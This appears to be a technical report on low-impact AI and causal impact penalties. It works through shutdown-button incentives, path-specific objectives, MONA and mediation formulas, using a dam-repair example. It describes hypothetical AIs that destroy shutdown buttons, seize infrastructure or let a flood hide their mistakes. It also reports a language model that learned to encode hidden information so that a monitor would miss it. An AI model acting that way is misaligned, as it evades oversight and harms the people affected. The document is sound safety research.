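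| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | Nobody can press it | 9 | 0 |

An ordinary maximiser would destroy the button, because doing so actually earns 9 points. Pressing it earns 5, and the other two actions earn nothing.

Under Taylor's rule, destroying the button is no longer optimal, because the button stays unpressed and the AI would then have scored 10 by making 10 paperclips. Pressing the button isn't optimal either, because the AI would then have scored more by shutting down at once. The two actions that leave the button alone are also unstable. If the AI makes 10 paperclips, the humans press the button, and shutting down would then have scored more. If it shuts down, nobody presses the button, and making paperclips would have scored more.

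The only solution is to randomise. If the AI shuts down half the time and makes paperclips the other half, the button has a 50% chance of being pressed, and both actions have an expected score of 5. But the humans press the button exactly when the AI makes paperclips, so its real score is always zero. In a ten-step version of the game, a commenter calculated a solution with an expected score of about 5.6 by the AI's estimate and about 1.1 in reality. The rule removes the reason to tamper with the button, but the AI plans as if its actions don't affect the button, so it can score worse in the real world.

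Another comment describes an AI that ignores useful evidence. A coin toss decides whether someone will press the button. The AI sees the coin, and should make a paperclip if the button is going to be pressed and a staple if it isn't. Under Taylor's rule, it ignores the coin and always makes whichever product scores higher. Someone replied that the rule is meant to do this, since the coin matters only through the button. The first commenter wanted something more demanding, an AI that responds to signs of an approaching shutdown without trying to influence the shutdown.

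*A brief note on factoring out certain variables* suggests fixing the channel's probabilities in advance by assuming actions that the AI is not optimising. This avoids the search for a stable mixture, but the assumed actions may be unrealistic. If they are random, for instance, the humans may have no reason to press the button. The AI would then be sure that nobody will press it and wouldn't bother to look.

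A later comment describes a loophole in which the AI could enter a lottery and arrange for the button to be pressed if it loses. In every case where the button stays unpressed, the AI has won, so it would plan as if winning were certain. This works only if the AI treats the button's state as an observation. Taylor's formula avoids the loophole because it sets the button's state by intervention, do(B), which gives no information about the lottery.

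### The path-specific objective

A path-specific objective is a training goal that counts only the reward an action produces through chosen causal routes. Farquhar and colleagues designed it for what they call delicate state, which means parts of the world that are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs are one example. A market price can be another, because the law may forbid a trader to move it on purpose.

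The method has four steps:

1. Mark the delicate state. This divides the world into the delicate part, Z, and everything else, S.
2. Choose a default action, ā, and work out the value that Z would take if the agent did that. Call this value Z(ā).
3. Score each candidate action, a, by calculating the reward with Z set to Z(ā), while a affects everything else as usual.
4. Train the agent to take the actions with the highest scores.

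The score of an action is

U(a, Z(ā)) − U(ā, Z(ā))

The second term is the same for every candidate, so designers can leave it out. This is Pearl's path-specific effect, with the arrows from the agent's actions and S to Z removed. The resulting graph has no path from the decision to Z, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z. If the consequences unfold over several steps, the designers also have to assume a policy for the agent's later actions.

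When a task has several steps, experiments generally can't determine the score, because S affects the reward both directly and through later values of Z. That makes S a recanting witness. Farquhar and colleagues therefore calculate the score in a simulation, where the designers know all the rules.

They suggest three ways to choose the value of the delicate state:

| Baseline | Value that replaces the real one | What designers need |
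|---|---|---|
| Policy | The value Z would reach under a policy they trust | A simulation good enough to run that policy |
| State | The value a separate rule predicts from the current state | Knowledge of how Z usually changes |
| Fixed | The value Z already has | A record of that value, and a Z that changes little |

Farquhar and colleagues consider the policy baseline the most principled and treat the other two as approximations. With all three, the substituted value must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the incentive comes back. If the designers substituted the value Z takes under the agent's own action, they would recover the ordinary reward.

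Several earlier proposals fit this scheme. *Agent Incentives* proposes rewarding a recommendation system for the clicks that a separate model of the user's original preferences predicts. This amounts to a fixed baseline. Taylor's rule also fits, although it deals mostly with single decisions and takes the default from the agent's own behaviour.

### An ice cream and a simulated news feed

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the objective in a very simple world, where an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns only 1 point because it takes so long. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can get past by barging them into a river. The researchers marked the person's position as delicate and used a fixed baseline, so the agent evaluates each plan as if the person will stay where they are now.

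An agent with the ordinary objective pushes the person into the river and earns 10. The path-specific agent takes the long path and earns 1. In another version, the path-specific agent has a 10% chance of making a random move at each step, so it sometimes pushes the person in by accident and then takes the short path that this opens. Its average return in this version is 1.43. The agent can respond to a change in the delicate state, even though it gains nothing by planning one.

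The reward leaves out the harm to the person, so a higher return is not better here. When the researchers subtracted 11 points for barging, the ordinary agent's return was −1, the path-specific agent's was 1, and the version with random moves averaged 0.9. Designers could have penalised barging from the start in a world this simple, but the method is meant for cases where they don't know what penalty to write.

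The second experiment used a simulation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had built to study recommendation systems. A population of small neural networks recommends ten types of article to ten types of user, and each click earns a point. Users who click become more loyal, so the simulation samples them more often. Users also become more interested in the topics the system shows them. Every ten steps, copies of the best networks replace the worst.

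Farquhar and colleagues treated the users' preferences, but not their loyalty, as delicate, since it seems fair to earn loyalty through good recommendations. When choosing which networks to copy, they calculated each network's score with the preferences set to a baseline. The policy baseline used the preferences that random recommendations would have produced. The state baseline assumed that each user's preference for their favourite topic would grow slightly at each step, and the fixed baseline kept the starting preferences.

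Across 100 random seeds, all three baselines reduced the drift in preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy. The policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Loyalty changed about as much as it did under ordinary training, as the researchers intended. Each method added less than 15% to the training time.

None of the systems stopped users' preferences from drifting. Even random recommendations changed them, because the simulated users come to like whatever they see. An accurate system shows users their favourite topics more often, which strengthens those preferences even when the system has no incentive to change them. The experiment is good evidence that the method weakens an incentive when designers know the rules of the environment, but much weaker evidence about real users, whose preferences nobody can observe directly or simulate well.

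### Influence without a motive

An agent that no longer has a reason to use a causal route may still affect the variables on it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate state to be stable, meaning that unmotivated actions are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box that comes apart under the right pressure in the right places but survives fumbling, or even being used as a mallet. Political beliefs might be stable in this way, since people already hear arguments from many directions, but the preferences in the simulation were not.

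*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) uses the broader term "impact incentive" for an agent's tendency to influence a variable, whether for the sake of reward or as a side effect. The path-specific objective removes only influence for the sake of reward. Designers can show that a state is unstable by finding one ordinary behaviour that damages it. Showing that a state is stable is much harder, and Farquhar and colleagues describe it as an open challenge.

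Suppose the fastest way to repair the dam uses so much electricity that the AI has to run the power station itself. Marking the council's control of the station as delicate would ensure that the AI gained nothing from the council's loss of control, but the AI would still take the station because it needs the electricity.

### When two variables change together

The clearest objection to this family of methods is that removing the incentive on one variable has little practical meaning if another variable can act as a proxy for it. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) gave this warning in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, which contains an earlier version of the recommendation example. They proposed rewarding the system for the clicks it would have received if users' opinions had not changed.

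*Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) illustrates that warning with a mobile game. The game's AI matches each new player with a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon. The new player loses, blames the weapon, and buys it. The designers want to stop the AI from profiting by distorting players' opinions of the weapons, so they tell it to predict purchases as if each player's ranking of the weapons had not changed.

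This works if the choice is between a plain longsword and a flashy, expensive sword that is no better. The new player learns that swords are useful whichever one the opponent uses, and the opponent's choice affects only how the player ranks the two. With the ranking reset, the AI predicts that the player will buy the cheaper sword, so it has no reason to show off the expensive one.

Armstrong and Gorman then replace the flashy sword with an equally flashy mace. Watching someone fight with a mace changes a player's ranking and also starts to teach the player how to use one. The AI now has to predict what a player with the new skill but the old ranking would buy, and no such player appears in its data. Two explanations fit that data. Players may buy the mace because they rank it higher, in which case resetting the ranking works, or because they have learned to use it, in which case resetting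 the ranking changes nothing and the AI keeps promoting the mace.

The problem arises because the two variables have mutual information, meaning the value of one helps predict the value of the other. More data would help only up to a point. The AI might eventually meet an artist who ignores the weapons' power and buys the mace for its looks, and then base its plans for every player on that one artist.

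The researchers who had proposed the method agreed in the comments that an agent can influence a variable as a side effect even without a control incentive on it, especially when that variable and the reward are statistically related. They renamed the concept an *instrumental* control incentive to make the distinction clearer. Armstrong answered that the danger was greater than this suggested, because the agent can learn to behave exactly as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose.

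Armstrong is right that an agent that has to learn the rules from data may follow the wrong explanation, and that nothing in its experience will correct it. The problem is smaller if the designers know the rules. If they know that purchases depend on the ranking, resetting the ranking works for the mace as well as for the sword. If purchases depend on skill instead, the AI is using a route that nobody told it to ignore. One commenter suggested resetting skill as well, and then any other variable that turns out to matter, but each reset leaves the AI less able to raise sales at all.

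An exemption for a neutralised threat would also rely on situations that may never occur, such as a dam holding even though the AI did nothing. If the AI has to learn what would happen in such situations, it could make the same kind of mistake.

### Cutting every route through the future

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that doesn't require a list of the delicate variables. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose each step based on all the reward that follows. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains it on the immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The researchers use the graphical test to show that the MONA agent has a control incentive on the current state, the immediate reward and the approval, but not on later states or rewards. An ordinary agent has an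 incentive on all of them.

In one experiment, a language model had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the application from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, and they used a monitor to penalise any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the information in its wording, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for one nationality than another. When the researchers swapped the nationality labels, its decisions changed. With MONA, the model earned less reward, and swapping the labels did not change its decisions.

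The protection disappeared when the researchers based the approval on results. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of a model, let that copy make the loan decision, and used the outcome as the approval score. The approval now depended on what happened after the summary, which reopened the causal route that MONA is supposed to close. The model being trained soon learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen copy responded to it.

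MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step, and it leaves the agent with a reason to mislead the overseer. It may keep an agent from learning good plans that its overseers don't understand, and MONA's developers did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

### Removing a route from the penalty instead

All these methods change the agent's reward. An exemption for a neutralised threat would change which effects the AI is penalised for, but still give it the full reward for success. The designers therefore can't just mark the dam as delicate. With doing nothing as the default, the training would treat the dam as broken whatever the AI did, so every plan would get a task score of T × 0 = 0 and the AI would have no reason to repair anything. The task score has to depend on the state of the dam, and only the penalty can disregard it.

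Stability is also harder to achieve when designers remove a route from the penalty rather than from the reward. The AI may still have reasons to use the route, and the penalty no longer discourages it, so the variables on that route have to withstand deliberate influence as well as accidents. If designers remove the route from the reward instead, the AI gains nothing by using it, and the variables only have to withstand accidents.

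Excluding the power station from the penalty wouldn't be enough either. Disregarding a variable doesn't protect it, and Farquhar and colleagues distinguish their method from methods that try to keep part of the world unchanged. As with a penalty that counts only losses, the AI would lose its reason to seize the station but wouldn't gain a reason to leave it alone.

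## Three formulas for exempting effects that pass through the threat

Statisticians have three standard definitions of an effect that bypasses a mediator, devised for subjects such as medicine. Each suggests a different way to exempt the consequences of saving the dam. The impact penalties based on them, and the scores below, are this report's own.

Let V be the outcomes the penalty measures, a the AI's plan, and ā the plan of doing nothing. N is the threat variable, the node in the causal graph that represents whether the AI or anyone else has averted the catastrophe. In the dam example N is D, though real threats are harder to reduce to one variable. N(a) is the value N takes under plan a, and V(a, n) is the outcome if the AI follows plan a while an intervention holds N at n. The number of points for the difference between outcomes v and v′ is d(v, v′). As before, that is 1 point for every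 100 households and 5 points for a change in the council's control of the station.

The plain penalty is d(V(a), V(ā)), which compares a dry valley with a flooded one when the repair succeeds. The exempt versions assume the same dam condition for both valleys, and they differ in which condition they assume.

| Penalty | Formula | The dam in the two worlds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat in place | d(V(a, N(ā)), V(ā)) | Does what it would have done without the AI |
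| 2. Threat removed | d(V(a, 1), V(ā, 1)) | Holds |
| 3. Matched threat | d(V(a), V(ā, N(a))) | Does what it does under the AI's plan |

The threat-in-place penalty follows Pearl's natural direct effect. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Greenland had defined the same quantity in 1992 as the "pure direct effect". The threat-removed penalty follows the controlled direct effect, with the mediator fixed at "neutralised". The matched penalty follows the direct effect that holds the mediator at the value it takes with the treatment. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues, 2014) calls this the total natural direct effect.

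If the plan is to repair the dam and seize the station, then with the threat in place the dam fails despite the repair, so H = 0 and C = 0 × (1 − 1) = 0. Doing nothing also gives H = 0 and C = 0, so the penalty is 0. With the threat removed, the plan gives H = 1000 and C = 1 × (1 − 1) = 0, while doing nothing gives H = 1000 and C = 1 because the dam is sound. The household terms cancel out, and the penalty is 5 for the council's loss of the station. The matched penalty is also 5, because this plan actually saves the dam, so N(a) = 1.

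| Plan | Plain penalty | Threat in place | Threat removed | Matched threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seize the station only | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Repair the dam | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repair the dam and seize the station | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

If the AI earns T points for a dam that holds, under the threat-removed and matched penalties it scores T for the plain repair and T − 5μ for the repair with the seizure. The plain repair is therefore the best plan at every positive μ, though it was never the best plan under the plain penalty. Under the threat-in-place penalty, both repairs score T, so the AI has no reason to leave the station alone.

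A designer could easily pick the wrong formula by adapting the path-specific objective of Farquhar and colleagues. That objective computes the reward with the delicate variable set to the value it would have under the default action. Doing the same for the penalty produces the threat-in-place version.

### How the disaster hides the seizure

The seizure costs the council something only if the dam holds. Statisticians call a joint effect of this kind a mediated interaction. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives a formula for it, which in the present notation is

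Y(a, N(a)) − Y(ā, N(a)) − Y(a, N(ā)) + Y(ā, N(ā))

The first two terms make up the total natural direct effect, and the last two subtract the pure one. For council control under the plan of repair and seizure, the sum is 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1, so the council's entire loss is interaction. Daniel and colleagues explain that choosing between the pure and total definitions assigns the interaction to either the indirect effect or the direct one, and they consider the choice somewhat arbitrary in many settings. In an impact penalty the choice matters a great deal, because the indirect effect is exempt and assigning the interaction to it exempts the seizure from the penalty.

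Medical researchers face the same problem with competing events. *Separable Effects for Causal Inference in the Presence of Competing Events* (2019) defines a competing event as one that makes the event of interest impossible. *Illustrating implications of misaligned causal questions and statistics* (Kawahara, McGrath and Young, 2025) discusses a trial of oestrogen for prostate cancer in which some men died of heart disease. If oestrogen caused fatal heart attacks, it could appear to protect men against prostate cancer, because men who die of heart disease can't go on to die of prostate cancer. The flood is a competing event for the seizure, because the council can't lose control of a station that no longer exists.

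Krakovna and colleagues point out a small case of this in their own penalty, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. If an AI is driving on a winding road, doing nothing always leads to a crash that would spill any coffee in the car, so the AI isn't penalized for spilling it. Do-nothing baselines are still common, according to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026).

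How much the threat-in-place penalty misses depends on how much the disaster would destroy. If the threat is a burst dam, the penalty misses only the AI's effects on things in the flood's path. It would still count a blackout the AI caused in a city on higher ground, because the city survives the flood. If the threat is an asteroid that would destroy everything on Earth, then after the impact V(a, N(ā)) equals V(ā) for any plan whose effects stay on Earth, and the penalty for those effects is zero. The penalty would therefore restrain an AI least when its job is to save the whole world.

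One repair is to add K, the seizure itself, to the outcomes. The AI's crew takes the station before the flood arrives, so K is 1 under the plan and 0 under doing nothing, even if the dam fails in both worlds. If a change in K adds 5 points, the penalty with the threat in place rises from 0 to 5. But this works only if the designers thought of K. The AI might get the same control by buying the council's debts, which leaves K at 0. A penalty on millions of generic variables might register a trace of the AI's preparations, such as the fuel its crews burn before the flood. It would still not count anything the AI does in the valley after the date the flood would have come.

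### Exempting whatever depends on the rescue

A more intuitive rule would exempt anything that wouldn't have happened without the rescue. This is a version of the but-for test, which courts use to decide whether an act caused a harm. They consider whether the victim would have suffered the same harm if the defendant had not acted (*Causation in the Law*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

The but-for exemption turns out to be the threat-in-place penalty in another form. The whole change that the AI makes is V(a) − V(ā). The part that depends on the rescue is the part that disappears if the AI does everything in its plan but the threat stays as it was:

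V(a, N(a)) − V(a, N(ā))

*On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) notes that Robins and Greenland named this difference the total indirect effect. Subtracting it from the whole change leaves V(a, N(ā)) − V(ā), which is what the threat-in-place penalty measures.

Suppose a year after the repair the AI shuts down the valley's newspaper and starts reading the residents' letters. If the dam had burst, there would have been no newspaper and no letters, so the but-for exemption covers both acts, along with everything else the AI ever does to the valley. The same reasoning would wrongly excuse a surgeon who robbed a patient ten years after saving the patient's life, since the robbery also depends on the operation.

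The but-for test is too broad to settle legal liability alone. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *causation in the law* reports that critics consider it over-inclusive, under-inclusive or both. Courts therefore also require proximate cause, which can clear a defendant if the harm came about through a coincidence, or if someone else later caused it by a free and culpable act. A but-for exemption has no second requirement. An over-broad test leads a court to consider too many defendants, but when designers use it to grant exemptions, it excuses too many of the AI's effects.

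Designers could borrow from proximate cause and rule that each new choice by the AI breaks the chain that began with the rescue. The threat-removed and matched penalties already do much of this, because a separate arrow runs from the AI's plan to the seizure. Going further might bring back the value judgements that an impact penalty is supposed to avoid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scholars disagree about whether proximate cause is a matter of fact or of policy.

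The law also departs from the but-for test when one sufficient cause produces the harm before another can. It holds the first cause responsible, even though the harm would have happened anyway. An AI that takes a station the flood was about to destroy is in much the same position.

### Removing the threat or matching it

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, propose a measure of harm that treats such cases the same way as the matched penalty. In one of their examples, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost the clubs either way, so a comparison with the world where Alice does nothing shows no harm. Their path-specific measure keeps Eve's behaviour as it actually was. Eve stole nothing, so Bob would still have the clubs without Alice's theft, and the measure counts the theft as harm.

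*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) drops the comparison with a default action and instead adds a default level of utility to the causal model. If the designers set that level at "the council keeps its station", the flood can't hide the seizure, and they don't need a threat variable. But they must still decide what level each person is entitled to, which requires a value judgement for every outcome that matters.

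The threat-removed and matched penalties are equal for each of the two repairs but differ for seizing the station and letting the dam fail. The threat-removed penalty for that plan is 5, because the council would have lost its station if the dam had held. The matched penalty is 0, because the flood destroys the station in both worlds.

This difference can affect whether the AI carries out the rescue. Suppose it has already seized the station by mistake, can't give it back, and must now decide whether to repair the dam. Under the matched penalty, it scores T − 5μ if it repairs the dam and 0 if it lets the valley flood. If μ is above T/5, it prefers the flood, which wipes out the evidence of the seizure. This is another case of offsetting, in which the AI uses the catastrophe to cancel its penalty. Under the threat-removed penalty, it scores T − 5μ for the repair and −5μ for the flood, so it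 always repairs the dam.

The threat-removed penalty has the opposite weakness, because it leaves out harms that matter only if the rescue fails. Suppose the repair now fails one time in ten, and the AI disconnects the valley's flood sirens to get enough electricity for the work. Without the sirens, a flood would kill 40 more people, at 1 point each. The penalties for disconnecting the sirens are then:

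- 0 with the threat removed, because the dam holds in both worlds and nobody needs a siren.
- 4 on average with a matched threat, because the dam fails in one case in ten.
- 40 with the threat in place, because the dam fails in both worlds.

So the threat-in-place penalty still has some use, because adding it to the threat-removed penalty would catch both the seizure and the sirens. However, the AI would then lose all 40 points for a danger that arises only one time in ten. If the rescue is almost certain to work, the threat-removed penalty looks safer than the matched penalty, since it gives the AI no reason to use a disaster to hide its mistakes. The matched penalty has an advantage when the rescue may well fail, because it counts what happens in that case.

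### Harm done by the means of rescue

None of the formulas exempts the harm that the AI does in order to save the dam. Suppose the repair crews need the valley's only road, and the AI closes it to everyone else for a month. This costs local businesses enough trade to add 8 points. The closure helps to save the dam, but it affects trade by a separate route:

```
plan ──→ road closure ──→ dam holds ──→ households
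              │
              └─────────→ lost trade
```

The lost trade doesn't pass through the dam, so the threat-removed and matched penalties both count all 8 points. The rescue scores T − 8μ, so the AI lets the valley flood if μ is above T/8. The plain penalty might not have counted the closure at all, since the flood would have stopped the trade anyway. An exemption can therefore remove the penalty for the AI's success while increasing the penalty for its methods.

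This is useful for a small repair. If another method closes only one lane and has a penalty of 2 points, the AI has a reason to choose it. It becomes a problem in emergencies that call for drastic measures. Stopping a pandemic might require closing borders and tracking everyone's contacts, and the AI would lose points for each closed border and tracked person. In Schimpf and Fluri's example of melting the world's GPUs, the exemption would cover humanity's survival, but not the GPUs. Designers have to choose μ and T before they know how drastic the measures will be. If they set the penalty high enough to prevent abuses in ordinary times, it may also prevent the AI from carrying out the rescue they built it for.

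Richens and colleagues describe two cases that show why it is difficult to find a formula that excuses necessary harms and still counts the others. In the first, Alice steals a dollar from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing two. In the second, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't reach him, shoots him so that he dies without pain. Most people would say that Alice harmed Bob by stealing the dollar but not by firing the shot. Yet both cases have the same causal model, with different labels on the variables. The path-specific measure therefore gives a harm of 1 in both, and the measure that includes every path gives 0 in both. Richens and colleagues conclude that the two cases call for different measures.

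No formula computed from the causal model alone can treat the two cases differently, so someone has to judge which means are acceptable. Arbital suggests that an AI could use an impact measure to show its operators every large effect of a plan, in order of size, and ask about each one. That would let the operators approve the road closure and refuse the seizure. The article also warns that an AI planning across several tasks might look for consequences that its programmers would approve by mistake.

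### What designers need to know

Designers can calculate all three penalties when they know every rule, as they do for the dam. Otherwise they have to estimate the penalties, and each formula includes an outcome that is hard or impossible to observe.

| Penalty | Outcome that is hard to observe | What designers need in order to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat in place | The AI acts, but the threat does what it would have done without the AI | An independence assumption across two worlds, and no variable that the plan changes and that affects both the threat and the outcomes |
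| Threat removed | The AI does nothing, and the threat is absent | A clear meaning for "absent", records of whatever affects both the threat and the outcomes, and cases in which an idle AI and an absent threat coincide |
| Matched threat | The AI does nothing, but the threat does what it does under the AI's plan | The same independence assumption as for threat in place, and cases that combine an idle AI with each state of the threat that the plan could produce |

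Pearl's estimate of the natural direct effect relies on the same independence assumption, which *Model-Robust Direct Effect Under Confounder-Mediator Ambiguity* (2026) still treats as standard. In the dam example, whether the dam would hold under one plan must be independent of how the valley would fare under another plan with the dam in a given state. If the plan is certain to save the dam, N(a) is always 1, so the matched penalty equals the threat-removed penalty and the assumption isn't needed.

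The road closure, as a means of rescue, is a problem here too. It is a recanting witness because it both helps save the dam and reduces trade, and experiments alone can't overcome that unless N is certain. Daniel and colleagues' conditions for the controlled direct effect allow such variables if researchers measure them, which is a practical reason to prefer the threat-removed penalty.

That penalty has its own difficulty, because "removed" is hard to define. *Defining and estimating causal direct and indirect effects* (2015) observes that researchers often have no known way to set a mediator to a chosen value. *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (2018) adds that it is hard even to imagine a study that eliminates competing events such as death. The designers can set D to 1 in a model without specifying how. But they still have to decide whether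 the dam was always sound or a stranger repaired it overnight, since the valley may differ between the two cases.

When outcomes depend on chance, designers can either compare the average outcomes of the two worlds or compare the worlds case by case and average the differences. Richens and colleagues show why this choice matters with the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, so comparing averages can't distinguish them. But out of every 100 patients, the second treatment kills 10 who would have survived without it.

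A case-by-case penalty would count those deaths, but it requires knowing how the same patient would have fared in both worlds. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) train treatment policies with a penalty for the share of patients who do worse than they would have under a reference treatment. Calculating that share requires assuming a correlation between each patient's two outcomes. The correlation cannot be estimated from any data, so they recommend trying a range of values. A case-by-case version of the threat-removed penalty would have the same problem.

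The most serious obstacle is a lack of data. The threat-removed penalty requires V(ā, 1), the state of the valley when the AI does nothing and the dam holds. The matched penalty also requires it when the repair succeeds. According to Kawahara and colleagues, such a quantity can be estimated from a trial only if every group of patients, on either treatment, includes some who avoid the competing event. The dam example violates this condition because the valley always floods if the AI does nothing, so observing more identical valleys would not help.

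If the dam had some chance of surviving on its own, the designers could find the missing cases by observing a large number of valleys. But when a threat occurs only once, they see either V(a), if the AI acts, or V(ā), if it doesn't. And even with a group of threatened valleys, no one would leave half of them without repairs to compare the outcomes.

When data are missing, statisticians sometimes calculate the range of values that the available data allow, as *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) does for natural direct effects. A cautious designer could use the top of this range as the penalty, but that would give the AI no reason to prefer the plain repair. With no data on V(ā, 1), the council might or might not have kept its station in that world, so the highest possible penalty for a change in control is 5 points whether or not the AI seizes the station.

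Designers would have to use evidence from elsewhere, most obviously the valley's own history. Last year, the dam held while the AI did nothing, and the council ran the station. This is good evidence about council control, but weaker evidence about anything the danger has changed, such as house prices or the number of families who have already left, because a valley that has just escaped a flood may not return to how it was.

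## Exemptions made by conditioning on success, dividing the task or moving the baseline

To use the penalties built from a causal graph, someone has to say how the valley would fare if the AI did nothing and something else dealt with the dam. Before anyone proposed using a graph, researchers tried other ways to let a low-impact AI do something large. Some compare only worlds in which the job succeeded, some split the job between AIs, and some move the baseline partway through. The inventors of these methods didn't test them on a threatened dam, so the dam examples below are this report's own.

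### Leaving the AI's message out of the penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein begin with an AI that sends out a message, O. If the AI stays off, a backup system sends a random message instead, so any message the AI might send could also have appeared without it. The penalty then compares worlds that contain the same message:

R = max over v of |P(V = v | AI on, O) − P(V = v | AI off, O)|

Suppose the AI sends the dam's engineers a set of repair instructions. In the comparison world, the backup system has produced the same instructions by luck, the engineers follow them, and the dam holds there too. The effect on the thousand households is the same in both worlds, so it cancels out. If the AI also breaks out of its computer and seizes the power station, the seizure happens in only one world, so it counts in full toward the penalty.

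This is close to the matched penalty, with the message in place of the dam. The backup system's message is purely random, so we learn nothing else about the comparison world from knowing that it sent these instructions. Conditioning on the message therefore gives the same answer as setting it by intervention.

The exemption covers everything that the message brings about. If the instructions tell the engineers to hand the station's controls to the AI, they do so in both worlds, and the AI takes the station without penalty. The method blocks the AI's other routes of influence and so confines the danger to the message, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the message can still be very dangerous. In *High impact from low impact*, Armstrong complains that a special output channel "feels like cheating".

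A random system would also almost never produce a sensible message. Armstrong and Levinstein consider replacing the random system with a chatbot or a human, so that a sensible message would no longer be a sign that the AI was on. But if the message counts toward the penalty again, a low-impact AI has a reason to imitate the chatbot perfectly and do nothing more. They therefore condition on how things turned out, not on what the message said.

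### Comparing only the worlds that went well

Suppose the AI's owners want stock-market advice and will announce that the advice was good if they have multiplied their fortune by ten after a year. This announcement, A, replaces O in the formula. The penalty now compares a world in which the AI gave advice and its owners got rich with a world in which a random message came out and they got rich anyway. The AI can make its owners rich without penalty, but it is still penalized for anything else it changes.

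Armstrong and Levinstein use the announcement because it is easier to define than getting rich. The announcement would be a dangerous goal to give the AI, since the AI could bring it about without making anyone rich. No AI is trying to do that in the comparison world, so the announcement is a fair sign of success there.

The method works only if success is reasonably likely without the AI. In one version, the designers know exactly how likely it is. The AI recommends one stock out of a thousand, and if the AI is off, a lottery picks one. Here A is the announcement that the chosen stock beat all the others, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance without the AI. A world where the lottery happens to pick the best stock is otherwise ordinary, and the AI has to keep the real world close to that one. Armstrong and Levinstein call this a "probability pump", because the AI raises the chance of something that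 might have happened anyway.

If success without the AI is much rarer, the few worlds where it happens may be strange in other ways. For example, with the AI off, the dam might hold because a dry spring keeps the water low, or because the army takes over the valley, repairs the dam and keeps the power station for itself. The table shows 100,000 such valleys, where A is a truthful announcement that the dam held.

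| | Saved by a dry spring | Saved by the army | R if the AI repairs the dam only | R if it also seizes the station |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The danger often passes | 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| The danger almost never passes | 1 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

When the danger often passes, the council keeps its station in 99% of the valleys that survive without the AI, and the penalty correctly discourages the AI from seizing the station. When the danger almost never passes, the army holds the station in 99% of the surviving valleys, so the AI gets a lower penalty by taking the station from the council than by leaving it alone.

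Mistaken announcements cause a similar problem. Suppose only one dam in a million would hold without the AI, but one official in 10,000 would mistakenly announce that a failed dam had held. About 99% of the announcements in the comparison world would then come from flooded valleys, and the households that the AI saves would count as impact again. If the dam is certain to fail without the AI, as in the original example, no truthful announcement is possible in the comparison world, so the formula would divide by zero. The threat-removed penalty avoids this, at least in a model, because do(D = 1) makes the dam hold however unlikely that was.

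Designers can sometimes use a lottery to give the rescue a small chance of succeeding without the AI. Suppose the dam has one weak spot, which could be in any of a thousand places, and the repair crew has time to reinforce only one place. If a lottery chooses the place whenever the AI is off, the dam holds in 1 case in 1,000, and those cases are otherwise ordinary. This works when the rescue only requires picking from a list. If it requires a hundred correct decisions with ten options each, a lottery would succeed once in 10¹⁰⁰ tries, and almost any mistake or freak event would be a likelier explanation for an announcement of success.

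### One laser and two AIs

Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest dividing the task between two AIs. In their asteroid case, one AI supplies the laser's x-coordinate and the other supplies the y-coordinate. The designers give each AI a goal that counts only what happens if the other AI is off. If the y-AI is off, the laser will miss whatever the x-AI does, so supplying the correct x has almost no impact and still earns the x-AI its task score. The same is true of the y-AI. In reality both AIs are on, both coordinates are right, and the laser deflects the asteroid.

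A commenter on *High impact from low impact* objected that the x-AI must allow for some chance that the right y arrives another way. That chance can be small. If a lottery picks y from a thousand values whenever the y-AI is off, the correct x raises the chance of saving the Earth by only 1 in 1,000, and the task score can outweigh the penalty for that increase.

The AIs don't have to believe anything false, as *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) explains. This answers other commenters' doubt that anyone could fool a clever AI in this way. Let Z be the event that the other AI is on. The designers give the x-AI a fixed score, c, if Z happens, and its ordinary score, U, if it doesn't. The x-AI may be almost certain that the other AI is on, but it can't change its score in that case, so it chooses as if Z were impossible. In the same way, an agent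 whose reward is fixed whenever a coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds. The proof requires that the AI cannot influence the probability of Z.

Some tasks without two natural halves can still be split. Suppose the engineers need to know whether to open a spillway. The designers choose a second yes-or-no question that is hard but unimportant, and whose two answers are equally likely. One AI reports whether the two questions have the same answer, and the other answers only the unimportant question. Either report alone gives the engineers no information about whether to open the spillway, but they can work out the answer from both.

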